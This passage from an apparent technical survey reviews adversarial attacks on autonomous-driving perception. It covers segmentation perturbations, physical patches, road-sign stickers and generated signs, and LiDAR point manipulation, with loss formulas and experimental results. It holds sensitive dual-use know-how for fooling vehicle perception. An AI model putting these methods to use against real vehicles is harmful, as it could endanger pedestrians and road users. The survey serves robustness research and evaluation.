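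Metzen and colleagues had the narrower goal of removing the pedestrians and leaving the rest of the map unchanged. To make each target map, they took the model's prediction and gave every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. They computed one universal perturbation that pushed the predictions for 1,700 training images towards these targets, with a budget of 10 brightness levels. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so the loss gave their pixels a weight of 0.9999 and all other pixels 0.0001. The loss also ignored pixels that already had the desired label with a confidence above 75%, so that the optimization focused on the rest.

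On new images, the perturbation hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the rest. Without the weighting, it hid only 41% but preserved 96%. A change to 14% of the background is considerable, and Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the map would probably become suspicious. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that perturbations computed for a single image removed pedestrians or cars while preserving the other classes completely, which left a plausible but wrong map.

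Metzen and colleagues also computed a perturbation that made the model output the same fixed street scene for any image. When they added it to the input of PSPNet, a different network, that network's IoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output matched the chosen scene with an IoU of only 9.5%, so an attacker without access to the model could ruin its segmentation map but not control what the map showed. Both perturbations require control over the digital image, and Metzen and colleagues did not attempt a physical attack.

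### Spreading the loss over the pixels

When projected gradient descent uses the average cross-entropy, much of each step goes toward changing pixels that are already mislabelled, a problem that attacks on classifiers do not have. If p is the probability the model gives a pixel's correct class, the derivative of −log p with respect to that class's raw score has size 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.99 therefore contributes 0.01, while a mislabelled pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. The mislabelled pixel has 99 times as much influence on the next step, although making its label even more wrong does not help the attacker.

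DAG avoids it by ignoring the wrong pixels, but some of these then become correct again. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, proposed a compromise that splits the loss in two:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_correct ℓ_j + λ/N · Σ_wrong ℓ_k, with λ(t) = (t − 1)/(2T)

T is the total number of steps, and t is the current step. At the first step λ is 0, and only correct pixels count. In a run of 100 steps, λ reaches 0.25 at step 51, where a wrong pixel has a third the weight of a correct one. By the last step the two weights are almost equal. DAG corresponds to keeping λ at 0 throughout.

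Gu and colleagues also showed that a short attack can make a model look more robust than it is. They tested a PSPNet that had undergone adversarial training, which means its training data included attacked images. Its mIoU on Cityscapes was 71.28 without an attack and 28.79 after ten steps of ordinary PGD, but it fell to 17.3 after 20 steps, 9.29 after 40, and 3.95 after 100.

Later attacks weight the pixels differently. MaskedPGD ignores pixels that are already misclassified, as DAG does, while CosPGD gives more weight to pixels whose prediction is still close to the truth. TsallisPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the predicted probability of the true class, and raises q from −2 to 1 during the attack. At q = −2, a pixel with p = 0.99 keeps 97% of its gradient and one with p = 0.01 keeps a millionth. At q = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko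 and colleagues compared these methods, running each for 300 steps. The table gives the mIoU that PSPNet retained on Cityscapes. DDC-AT is an adversarial training method once reported to make segmentation robust.

| Attack | Normal training, ε = 0.25/255 | DDC-AT, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| SegPGD | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| CosPGD | 5.8 | 1.5 |
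| MaskedPGD | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| TsallisPGD | 5.6 | 2.1 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank over all three datasets in the study, but its advantage came from the two other than Cityscapes. In all six Cityscapes settings, MaskedPGD reduced mIoU at least as much. The smallest budget, a quarter of a brightness level, is also somewhat artificial because rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change. A change of one full level can be stored, and with that budget even plain PGD reduced the normally trained model's mIoU to 1.0.

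Researchers still disagree on which pixels an attack should target first. TsallisPGD starts with pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the pixels the model is least confident about and spread the perturbation to those it is more confident about. They report that their attack is stronger than existing methods, but Matyasko and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

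### Did the "robust" models survive?

Different models are weak against different attacks, so a single attack can make a model look safer than it is. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) therefore introduces SEA, an ensemble that runs several attacks with different losses and keeps the worst result for the model. On ordinary photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, SEA reduced the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT model from 92.8% to 0.0%. At 2/255, accuracy was 3.9% under SegPGD alone and 0.2% under SEA.

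Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) went further in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, running ten attacks on 22 supposedly robust models. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes at 8/255. They retrained the SegPGD models because the originals were not public.

| Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked (%) | mIoU, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
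| DDC-AT (half the images attacked) | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD training (half attacked) | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD training (all attacked) | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

The models that kept nearly all their clean accuracy had no robustness. Training only on attacked images improved robustness but halved the clean mIoU, which is a large loss for a vehicle that will rarely be attacked.

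Croce and colleagues obtained a better trade-off by starting from a backbone that was already robust as an image classifier. Their model kept 71.7% accuracy under SEA at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was only slightly below that of a normally trained model. But its mIoU fell from 75.9 on clean images to 34.6 under attack. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack even when large ones are robust. They suggest that Croce and colleagues' models protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

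### What mean IoU hides

This matters for driving because a pedestrian is a small object. Mean IoU gives rare classes more weight than pixel accuracy does, but the usual calculation adds up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing, so one missing person makes little difference to the score.

Suppose a test set contains ten images of 10,000 pixels each. Road covers 50,000 pixels in total, buildings 29,000, sky 20,000 and pedestrians 1,000 (50 people of 20 pixels each). The model labels every pixel correctly unless it is attacked. One attack makes it label a single pedestrian as road. A separate attack makes it label half of the sky as building.

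| IoU (%) | Road | Building | Sky | Pedestrian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One pedestrian becomes road | 99.96 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Half the sky becomes building | 100 | 74.4 | 50.0 | 100 | 81.1 |

The first attack, which erases a pedestrian, leaves 980 of the 1,000 pedestrian pixels correct. The second, on the sky, leaves 29,000 correct building pixels out of the 39,000 that now carry or should carry that label. The sky attack lowers the mean by 18.9 points, about 37 times as much as erasing the pedestrian does, yet a planner that checks for free road and people in the way would receive the same information as before. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, erasing the pedestrian would lower the mean by only about 0.1 points.

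Halmosi and colleagues recommend also computing mIoU for each image separately and then averaging over the images. If the erased pedestrian was the only one in the image, the pedestrian IoU there falls to zero and the average over the ten images drops by 2.5 points. That is five times the drop in the usual score, but still far smaller than the effect of the sky. Neither average depends on whether the person was standing in front of the car. Metzen and colleagues used the share of pedestrian pixels hidden, which is a better indicator of danger, although it also doesn't distinguish a person on the pavement from one in the lane.

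*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that patches degraded the segmentation of simple classes such as sky less than that of other classes. A large fall in mIoU may therefore include dangerous errors, but confirming this requires results for individual classes and locations.

### Foundation models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for general use. SAM outlines whatever object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a click, rather than working from a fixed list of classes. An attacker may not know the prompt in advance, and *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes how attacks adapted to this. The first, Attack-SAM, used PGD on a specific image and prompt. A later attack removed the need to know the prompt by disrupting the image encoder's features,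 and DarkSAM introduced a universal perturbation that stops the model from segmenting objects. These methods do not directly carry over to SAM2, which also processes video, so *Vanish into Thin Air* presents a universal attack for it.

SAM3 takes a concept as its prompt and predicts whether that concept is present in the image. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this prediction as a new weakness and presents a universal perturbation that works across concepts. SAM3's design partly removes the usual difficulty of attacking segmentation, because if the model wrongly predicts that there are no pedestrians, the attacker does not need to change thousands of pixel labels separately. All these attacks alter the digital image, so they would matter for a vehicle only if it ran such a model and the attacker could edit its camera frames.

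### How a patch changes labels it does not touch

A patch is easier to use in the physical world, but it covers only a small part of the scene. It can still affect the labels of distant pixels whose receptive fields include it. Large receptive fields help a model use context, for example to recognise a pavement from the road beside it, but they also let more distant patches change the result. *Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) placed patches away from the target object and lowered mIoU by 30% to 100% on models with different receptive fields. In transformers, attention spans the whole image, so a patch can in principle influence any label.

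An attacker can also choose the new labels. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes IPatch, which changes the predicted class of regions far from the patch to a chosen one. Its loss amounts to −Σ log p_i(t_i), where t_i is the class the attacker wants at pixel i. Minimising it raises the probability of those classes even at pixels the patch does not cover.

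*Cross-Model Transferability* found that, in real-time segmentation models, the effects of patches remained local in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers. Patches also had little effect on models other than the one they were computed for.

### Patches on driving scenes

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches in three increasingly realistic settings. They computed the patches with a loss that excludes the pixels under the patch and, like SegPGD, shifts its weight from correctly classified pixels to misclassified ones. They made a fixed version of each patch, which always sat in the centre of the image, and a robust version, optimised to work on average over random positions, sizes and noise. Their baseline was a random pattern of the same size.

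The first test inserted the patches digitally into 500 Cityscapes images. The table gives mIoU in per cent for the largest patch, which covered 8.6% of the image.

| Model | No patch | Random | Robust | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 54 | 19 | 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 65 | 45 | 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 67 | 1 | 0 |

The random pattern alone lowered scores by 12 to 18 points, a drop that would have been attributed to the attack without this baseline. PSPNet, the only one of the four models not designed for real-time use, was by far the weakest. In the supplementary material, Nesti and colleagues also tested medium-sized robust patches on models they were not computed for. A patch computed for BiSeNet reduced that model's mIoU to 29 but left ICNet's at 62, close to its 67 with a random pattern.

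The second test used billboards at three places in the CARLA simulator, with patches measuring 3.75 m by 7.5 m. The fixed patches had little or no more effect than random ones. Nesti and colleagues added a version that used the exact positions of the billboard and the camera. Compared with a random pattern, it lowered mIoU by 13 points in two of nine combinations of model and place, and by only 2 to 6 points in the other seven.

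For the third test, Nesti and colleagues printed a robust patch as a 1 m by 2 m poster and filmed it on a street, with ICNet as the target. The poster visibly changed the labels around it but did not affect distant parts of the map. A random poster did not visibly change the surrounding labels. The effect grew as the car approached. These images had no correct labels, so the team could not calculate an mIoU, and the evidence consists of example frames. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks, though they note that the poster was smaller than a legal billboard. The simulated billboards had 14 times the poster's area, and most of them also had only a modest effect.

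A follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, again found that the effect was often confined to the area around the patch. This limits the damage, but a patch on a roadside billboard can still cause harm because people walking past may be in that area. In the simulator, parts of the pavement vanished from ICNet's map when the car came close to a patched billboard.

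## Do camera attacks survive printing, distance and light?

An attack that works on stored images often loses much of its effect when printed, as the street poster of Nesti and colleagues did. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes four obstacles to attacking a real road sign. The camera's distance, its angle and the light keep changing. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, while most digital attacks spread their changes over the whole image. The camera may not pick up a change of only a few brightness levels. A printer cannot produce every colour, and it reproduces the others with some error.

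Slight misalignment can remove almost all of an attack's effect on the linear detector from the earlier FGSM example. The detector's score for a car fell by 2.0 because all 10,000 pixel changes pushed it in the same direction. Suppose the camera moves so that each change lands on the neighbouring pixel. If the weights of neighbouring pixels have unrelated signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.02, no more than with random noise. Real networks tolerate small shifts better, but the attacker still loses the exact alignment that made the tiny changes add up.

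Distance also removes detail. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 76 cm stop sign is about 500 pixels wide at 1.5 m, 63 at 12 m and 15 at 50 m. At 50 m, each pixel averages the light from a 5 cm wide patch of the sign, so any finer pattern disappears.

### Averaging, printable colours and smoothness

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the changing view part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered image x′ that works on average over many views:

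maximise over x′: E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

T is a distribution of transformations t, such as rotation, scaling, added noise and changes in brightness. The first term is the model's log-probability for y*, the attacker's target class. The second is the visible difference d from the original x after t is applied to both, weighted by λ. At each step, the optimiser draws new transformations and averages their gradients. For a solid object, t renders it from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the rendering is a linear combination of pixels in the surface texture, so the optimiser can compute the gradient with respect to the texture.

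Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on an image classifier. They altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier output the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labeled a 3D-printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible perturbation. The average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for simulated 3D objects as for flat images.

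A second addition penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, define this non-printability score as:

L_nps = Σ_p min_(c∈C) |p − c|

For each pixel p of the patch, the score adds the distance to the nearest colour in C, the set of printable colours. Eykholt and colleagues multiply the distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. Both versions are zero if every colour is printable, but the product is sensitive to the number of colours in the set. If a pixel is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, the minimum is 0.5, but the product is about 10⁻⁹ and barely penalises the pixel.

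The third addition is total variation, a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ_(i,j) √[ (p_(i,j) − p_(i+1,j))² + (p_(i,j) − p_(i,j+1))² ]

The smoothness penalty L_tv is zero for a patch of uniform colour and large for a noisy one. A smooth pattern has less fine detail to lose to blur and distance. Thys and colleagues minimise αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj, where L_nps is the printability penalty and L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. They choose the weights α and β by experiment and randomly vary the patch's rotation, size, noise and lighting during the search.

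In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how much each addition contributes. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D models from photographs, inserted patches aimed at image classifiers, and rendered the scenes from many viewpoints. Without EOT, a patch had almost no effect away from the original view. Training with changes in perspective, rotation and scale made patches work over a much wider range of views, but training only with blur, noise and compression left success near zero. The smoothness penalty helped slightly, and the printability penalty made no consistent difference. Because a renderer can display any colour, the printability result is weak evidence about real printing, but it does suggest that restricting the colours barely weakens the attack.

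The smoothness penalty had a larger effect in one test by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They computed a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Removing the penalty made the patch clearly weaker against Faster R-CNN, raising its mAP under attack from 29.3 to 37.8, but raised YOLOv5's only from 23.6 to 25.0. These patches were digital too, so neither team measured how much the two penalties help when a patch is printed.

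### What the attacker must touch or control

An attacker needs access to an object to put a patch or sticker on it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this ties an attack on a road sign to one location, where a routine inspection can find it. An appearing attack avoids this problem by using a pattern that the detector mistakes for a sign, which the attacker can put on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt. In both cases the pattern is flat, so it looks smaller to the camera from a distance and narrower from the side.

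A camouflage attack covers a vehicle's body with a computed texture, so some of the pattern is visible to the camera from every direction. The attacker needs control of the whole vehicle, a 3D model of it, and a way to paint or wrap it accurately. The texture has to work on curved panels under changing reflections, so the match between the renderer and the real paint matters more than it does for a flat poster.

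Light attacks don't physically alter the object, and Li and colleagues include shadows in this category. Bright sunlight weakens a projected pattern because a projector can only add light. A shadow can only darken a surface, and it moves with its light source. The attacker must also keep the light on the right spot while the vehicle moves. Other attacks aim light at the camera instead. Liao, Yan and colleagues write in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* that a strong light can temporarily blind a camera, and that a finely controlled laser can change the colour the system detects in a traffic light.

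Other attacks also target the camera rather than the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes a dotted sticker on the camera, which can affect every object of the chosen class without changing the objects themselves. The paper presents this as an advantage, but the attacker needs access to the victim's own vehicle.

Electromagnetic interference can corrupt rows of an image between the sensor and the computer, which produces coloured strips. Liao and colleagues simulated these strips on 10,000 images of road traffic, without computing a pattern to fool the model. On highways, the mAP of YOLOP, a model that detects objects and segments the drivable area, fell from 74.2 to 57.5 with one to six strips and to 21.2 with 13 to 20. Its mIoU for the drivable area fell only from 91.7 to 80.0. Liao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the harm to detectors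 from simulated strips and from 300 images with real interference, which supports the simulation but does not prove that the two are equally harmful.

### Does the pattern matter, or only the covering?

A patch hides part of the object underneath, so even a meaningless patch can make a detector fail. To separate this effect from that of the computed pattern, Li and colleagues also tested random patches and random body textures in the CARLA simulator. A camera followed the target car at 20 m, and each test used 400 frames. They computed the patterns on one map and tested them on another, using two detectors they had retrained on CARLA images. The table gives the AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5. DAS and TPA are methods of computing a camouflage texture.

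| Pattern on the car | YOLOv5, first map | YOLOv3, first map | YOLOv5, second map | YOLOv3, second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Random patch | 24.3 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Optimised patch | 16.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 73.6 |
| Random texture | 98.2 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Optimised texture (DAS) | 56.2 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Optimised texture (TPA) | 62.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 56.9 |

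On the first map, YOLOv5 lost 83.3 points to the optimised patch and 75.5 to a random one, so about nine tenths of the attack's apparent success required no optimisation. On the second map, YOLOv3 lost 25.7 points to the optimised patch but only 3.4 to a random one, so the share due to optimisation depends heavily on the detector and the scenes. Across the four columns, optimising the pattern added 8 to 22 points to the loss from a random patch.

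Random textures, by contrast, lowered performance by at most 3.5 points, while optimised ones lowered it by 34 to 50. The patch usually did more damage overall, but optimising the pattern made more difference for the textures. The area covered cannot explain this, since a body texture covers more of the car than a patch does. A more likely explanation is that a texture follows the car's surface and leaves its outline and other familiar features visible, while a patch can hide some of them.

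For people, the computed pattern matters more. Thys and colleagues digitally inserted patches into photographs of pedestrians and measured YOLOv2's recall, counting its detections in the clean images as 100%. Recall was 87% with a patch of random noise and 26% with the most effective optimised patch. It was 78% with a patch optimised to minimise only the score for the class "person", and 39% with one optimised to minimise the product of that score and objectness. One patch made with this combined loss came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

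A plain white patch can be a harder control to beat than random noise. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, a white patch left three detectors with an average mAP of 50.5, compared with 56.3 for noise and 28.3 for the computed patch. NPAP, an earlier attack in the same comparison, left 42.7, which is nearly 14 points below noise but less than 8 below white. The comparison does not include a score for uncovered images, so readers cannot tell how much of the total damage came from covering the objects.

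### Road signs, from stickers to generated images

Eykholt and colleagues' attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), became the standard example of a physical attack on road signs. It minimises:

λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E[ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M confines the change δ to chosen parts of the sign, such as areas shaped like graffiti. NPS is the printability score, and J is the model's loss for the attacker's target class y*. The average runs over images x_i of the sign, and T_i fits the stickers to the sign's position in each image. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, because a simulation may miss some physical effects. Athalye and colleagues had used only simulated transformations.

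Researchers photographed altered stop signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 m away. Black and white stickers in an abstract design made one classifier identify the signs as 45 mph speed limit signs from all 15 positions, and stickers imitating graffiti did so from 10. When filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the abstract design succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The researchers tested the 12 m distance only head-on and the widest angle, 60°, only at 1.5 m, so the results do not cover distant signs seen from the side.

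The targets were also easier than a vehicle's perception module. Both were classifiers, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand before classification. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers' success fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other. A detector has to find the sign first, and *Adversarial camera stickers* notes that the RP2 signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* then extended the method to YOLOv2, with a pattern that could fill the sign's whole red area.

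In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, by Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign reader. The team had no access to the reader's model and saw only its final output. They computed altered speed-limit signs on their own classifiers and restricted the changes to shades of grey, so that the changes could pass for wear or sun damage. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a screen and tested them with a camera and a different classifier. About 100 fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly, and the team chose a smaller set of these to print.

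The car drove past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of them fooled the sign reader, and these worked on almost every lap, which is strong evidence that the attack transferred to the real system. However, the 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening. If the same rate held for all 100 or so signs on the shortlist, about 40 would work, under 3% of the candidates. The figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored the attacks. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, although missing a speed limit could matter to a driver, and a freeze of about a minute as a success.

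More recent attacks use text-to-image diffusion models, which generate a picture from a written description by gradually removing noise. They aim to produce an image that people see as a logo or graffiti but the detector identifies as a road sign, so an image that still contains the word "STOP" is closer to a counterfeit sign than to a hidden attack. An earlier attempt, NDD, often failed with both people and detectors. Ma and colleagues reported a success rate of 15.3% for it, and 68% of the participants in their user study recognised its images as ordinary road signs.

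Ma and colleagues' method, DiffSign, adds a loss that steers the image away from such recognisable features and concentrates the optimisation on the main object. It also lets the attacker choose a style, which matters for signs that the diffusion model represents poorly. In an ablation, success was 82.2% for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed-limit signs. The full method averaged 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign. It also succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial car brands. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than RP2 provided, but a perception error such as a false stop sign is not enough to predict how the car will drive.

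### Distances and angles in recent tests

Yuan and Zhang made the most detailed recent measurements by distance and angle. They printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed each object about 305 times. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which a transformer classifier output the attacker's target class. It also gives two predictions of that percentage for the same camera positions, one from pasting a geometrically transformed patch onto the image and one from Yuan and Zhang's 3D reconstruction.

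| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
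| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |

The printed patches worked in 45% of all photographs, but success rates ranged from almost zero to two thirds. Success fell to between 20% and 25% beyond 3 m, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.2 seconds. Angle had no consistent effect. Patches viewed from more than 45° to the side worked least often at under 1 m and most often at 1 to 3 m, perhaps because the groups of photographs contain different mixes of objects.

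Researchers often test physical attacks by pasting a patch onto an image instead of printing it. Here, that method predicted 60% success in a group where the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang's reconstruction avoids that error. It matches the overall success rate to within one percentage point, but partly by luck, because its errors in different groups offset each other. Beyond 3 m, the range most relevant to driving, it overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points.

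They also tested two current detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, but only in rendered scenes. In 28 scenes from the Waymo dataset, patches on road signs made the detectors miss more signs, but the effect fell quickly as the view changed. It fell unevenly because a roadside sign is on one side of the car, so moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique. The two detectors were also vulnerable from different positions, so success against one from a given view doesn't reliably predict success against the other.

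Several other recent physical tests took place at short range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches worked best head-on at 1 to 1.5 m and still acceptably at 30° to either side. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to compute two bars that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four undefended classifiers, each tested at four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m, misread the sign in 10 of the 16 cases. Because the bars hide a good part of the sign, a test with blank bars would be needed to show how much the pattern contributed. Zhu and colleagues tested printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors, but their only physical evidence is example images, which are not enough to calculate a success rate.

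Short range favours the attacker, partly because a close object fills more of the image. Chen and colleagues tested OpenPilot's distance estimates by putting digital patches on the car ahead. Under Auto-PGD, the average error was about four times as large at ranges up to 20 m as at 20 to 80 m.

One test with a real vehicle did produce errors farther away. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car with a front camera approached a printed stop sign from 50 m. The sign carried a pattern from ShapeShifter, an older attack that uses EOT. The pattern fooled the object detector at 25 m and 20 m. The attack targeted only the detector, and the car's instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately, still found the sign at both distances.

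## How can a recorded LiDAR frame be altered to fool detection and segmentation?

A digital attack on an image can only change pixel values, but an attack on a LiDAR scan can also add or remove points. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, consider point clouds harder to attack than images. Even so, some detectors lose most of their accuracy when an attacker moves points by a few centimetres.

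### Moving, removing and adding points

To move points, the attacker looks for a displacement δ_i for each point p_i that raises the detector's loss:

maximise L_det({p_i + δ_i}) subject to ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

With ε = 10 cm, each point can move anywhere within 10 cm of its original position. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead describes a limit on the distance between the altered cloud as a whole and the original. If that limit were a Euclidean distance of 10 cm and all 100,000 points in a cloud moved equally, each could move only about 0.3 mm.

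To remove points, the attacker first needs to know which ones matter. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, give each point a saliency score:

s_i = ‖∂L_det/∂p_i‖₂

The score measures how much the loss changes when a point moves slightly, so it only approximates the effect of deleting that point. Neighbouring points can also substitute for each other, so a point may become important only after its neighbours are deleted. The attack therefore deletes the highest-scoring points in several rounds and recalculates the scores after each round.

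To add points, the attacker places copies at the most salient locations and then shifts only the copies to raise the loss. A penalty keeps the altered cloud X′ close to the original cloud X, as measured by the Chamfer distance:

D(X, X′) = (1/|X|) Σ_(p∈X) min_(p′∈X′) ‖p − p′‖ + (1/|X′|) Σ_(p′∈X′) min_(p∈X) ‖p′ − p‖

The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each original point to the nearest altered one, plus the average in the other direction. Because it averages over the whole scan, a few badly misplaced points barely change it. For example, adding 300 points to a scan of 100,000, each half a metre from the nearest real point, gives a distance of about 0.0015 m. Shifting every point by 1 cm can give 0.02 m, about 13 times as much, even though the 300 floating points look far stranger.

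### How much accuracy the detectors keep

*LiDAR-SHIELD* applies all three operations to the voxel-based detector SECOND and the pillar-based PointPillars, with full access to each model. The test data are real scans from KITTI and 3,000 simulated frames from CARLA. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector kept.

| Change to the scan | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
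|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved up to 5 cm | 90.9 | 33.0 | 89.1 | 22.8 |
| Points moved up to 7 cm | 83.1 | 19.6 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| Points moved up to 10 cm | 65.5 | 10.6 | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% of points removed | 83.2 | 80.3 | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| 1.0% removed | 74.2 | 62.1 | 91.8 | 85.2 |
| 1.5% removed | 68.0 | 57.4 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
| 300 points added, shifted up to 0.3 m | 71.7 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 95.9 |
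| 300 added, up to 0.5 m | 65.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| 300 added, up to 0.7 m | 71.1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 89.7 |

Moving points did by far the most damage to PointPillars. The results include no test with random movements of the same size, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the computed pattern.

The 1.5% limit on removed points applies to the whole scan. In a scan of 100,000 points, it allows 1,500 deletions, enough to erase 15 distant cars with 100 points each. The Chamfer distances suggest that the attack did something similar. For PointPillars on KITTI, the distance was 0.062 after 1.5% of the points were removed. If *LiDAR-SHIELD* uses the formula above, with distances in metres, the deleted points were on average about 4 m from the nearest surviving point (0.062/0.015). That would mean the attack deleted isolated points or whole clusters, because thinning out a surface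 would leave surviving points close by.

On KITTI, both detectors performed slightly better under attack when the limit for added points rose from 0.5 to 0.7 m. The larger limit includes every position that the smaller one allows, so a good search would do at least as much damage with it. *LiDAR-SHIELD* suggests that large limits push the points out of the most influential regions, which would mean that the search failed.

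### Do pillars or voxels resist better?

SECOND's apparent resistance to moved points may come partly from faulty gradients. Many voxel-based detectors represent each voxel by the mean position of its points. Every point in the voxel then has the same gradient, so the attack pushes them all in the same direction. The gradient is also valid only while the points stay in their voxels. SECOND's standard voxels on KITTI are 5 cm wide, so a point that moves 10 cm sideways always leaves its voxel, and the network then processes a different set of occupied voxels.

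Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested this on SECOND. They first kept the original assignment of points to voxels, then recomputed it after the attack, and finally recomputed it with every movement reversed. The table gives the percentage of its clean mAP that SECOND kept on KITTI.

| Largest movement | Original voxels | Recomputed voxels | Recomputed, movement reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 99.4 | 101.8 | 92.0 |
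| 7 cm | 99.2 | 103.2 | 85.7 |
| 10 cm | 98.6 | 93.8 | 70.8 |

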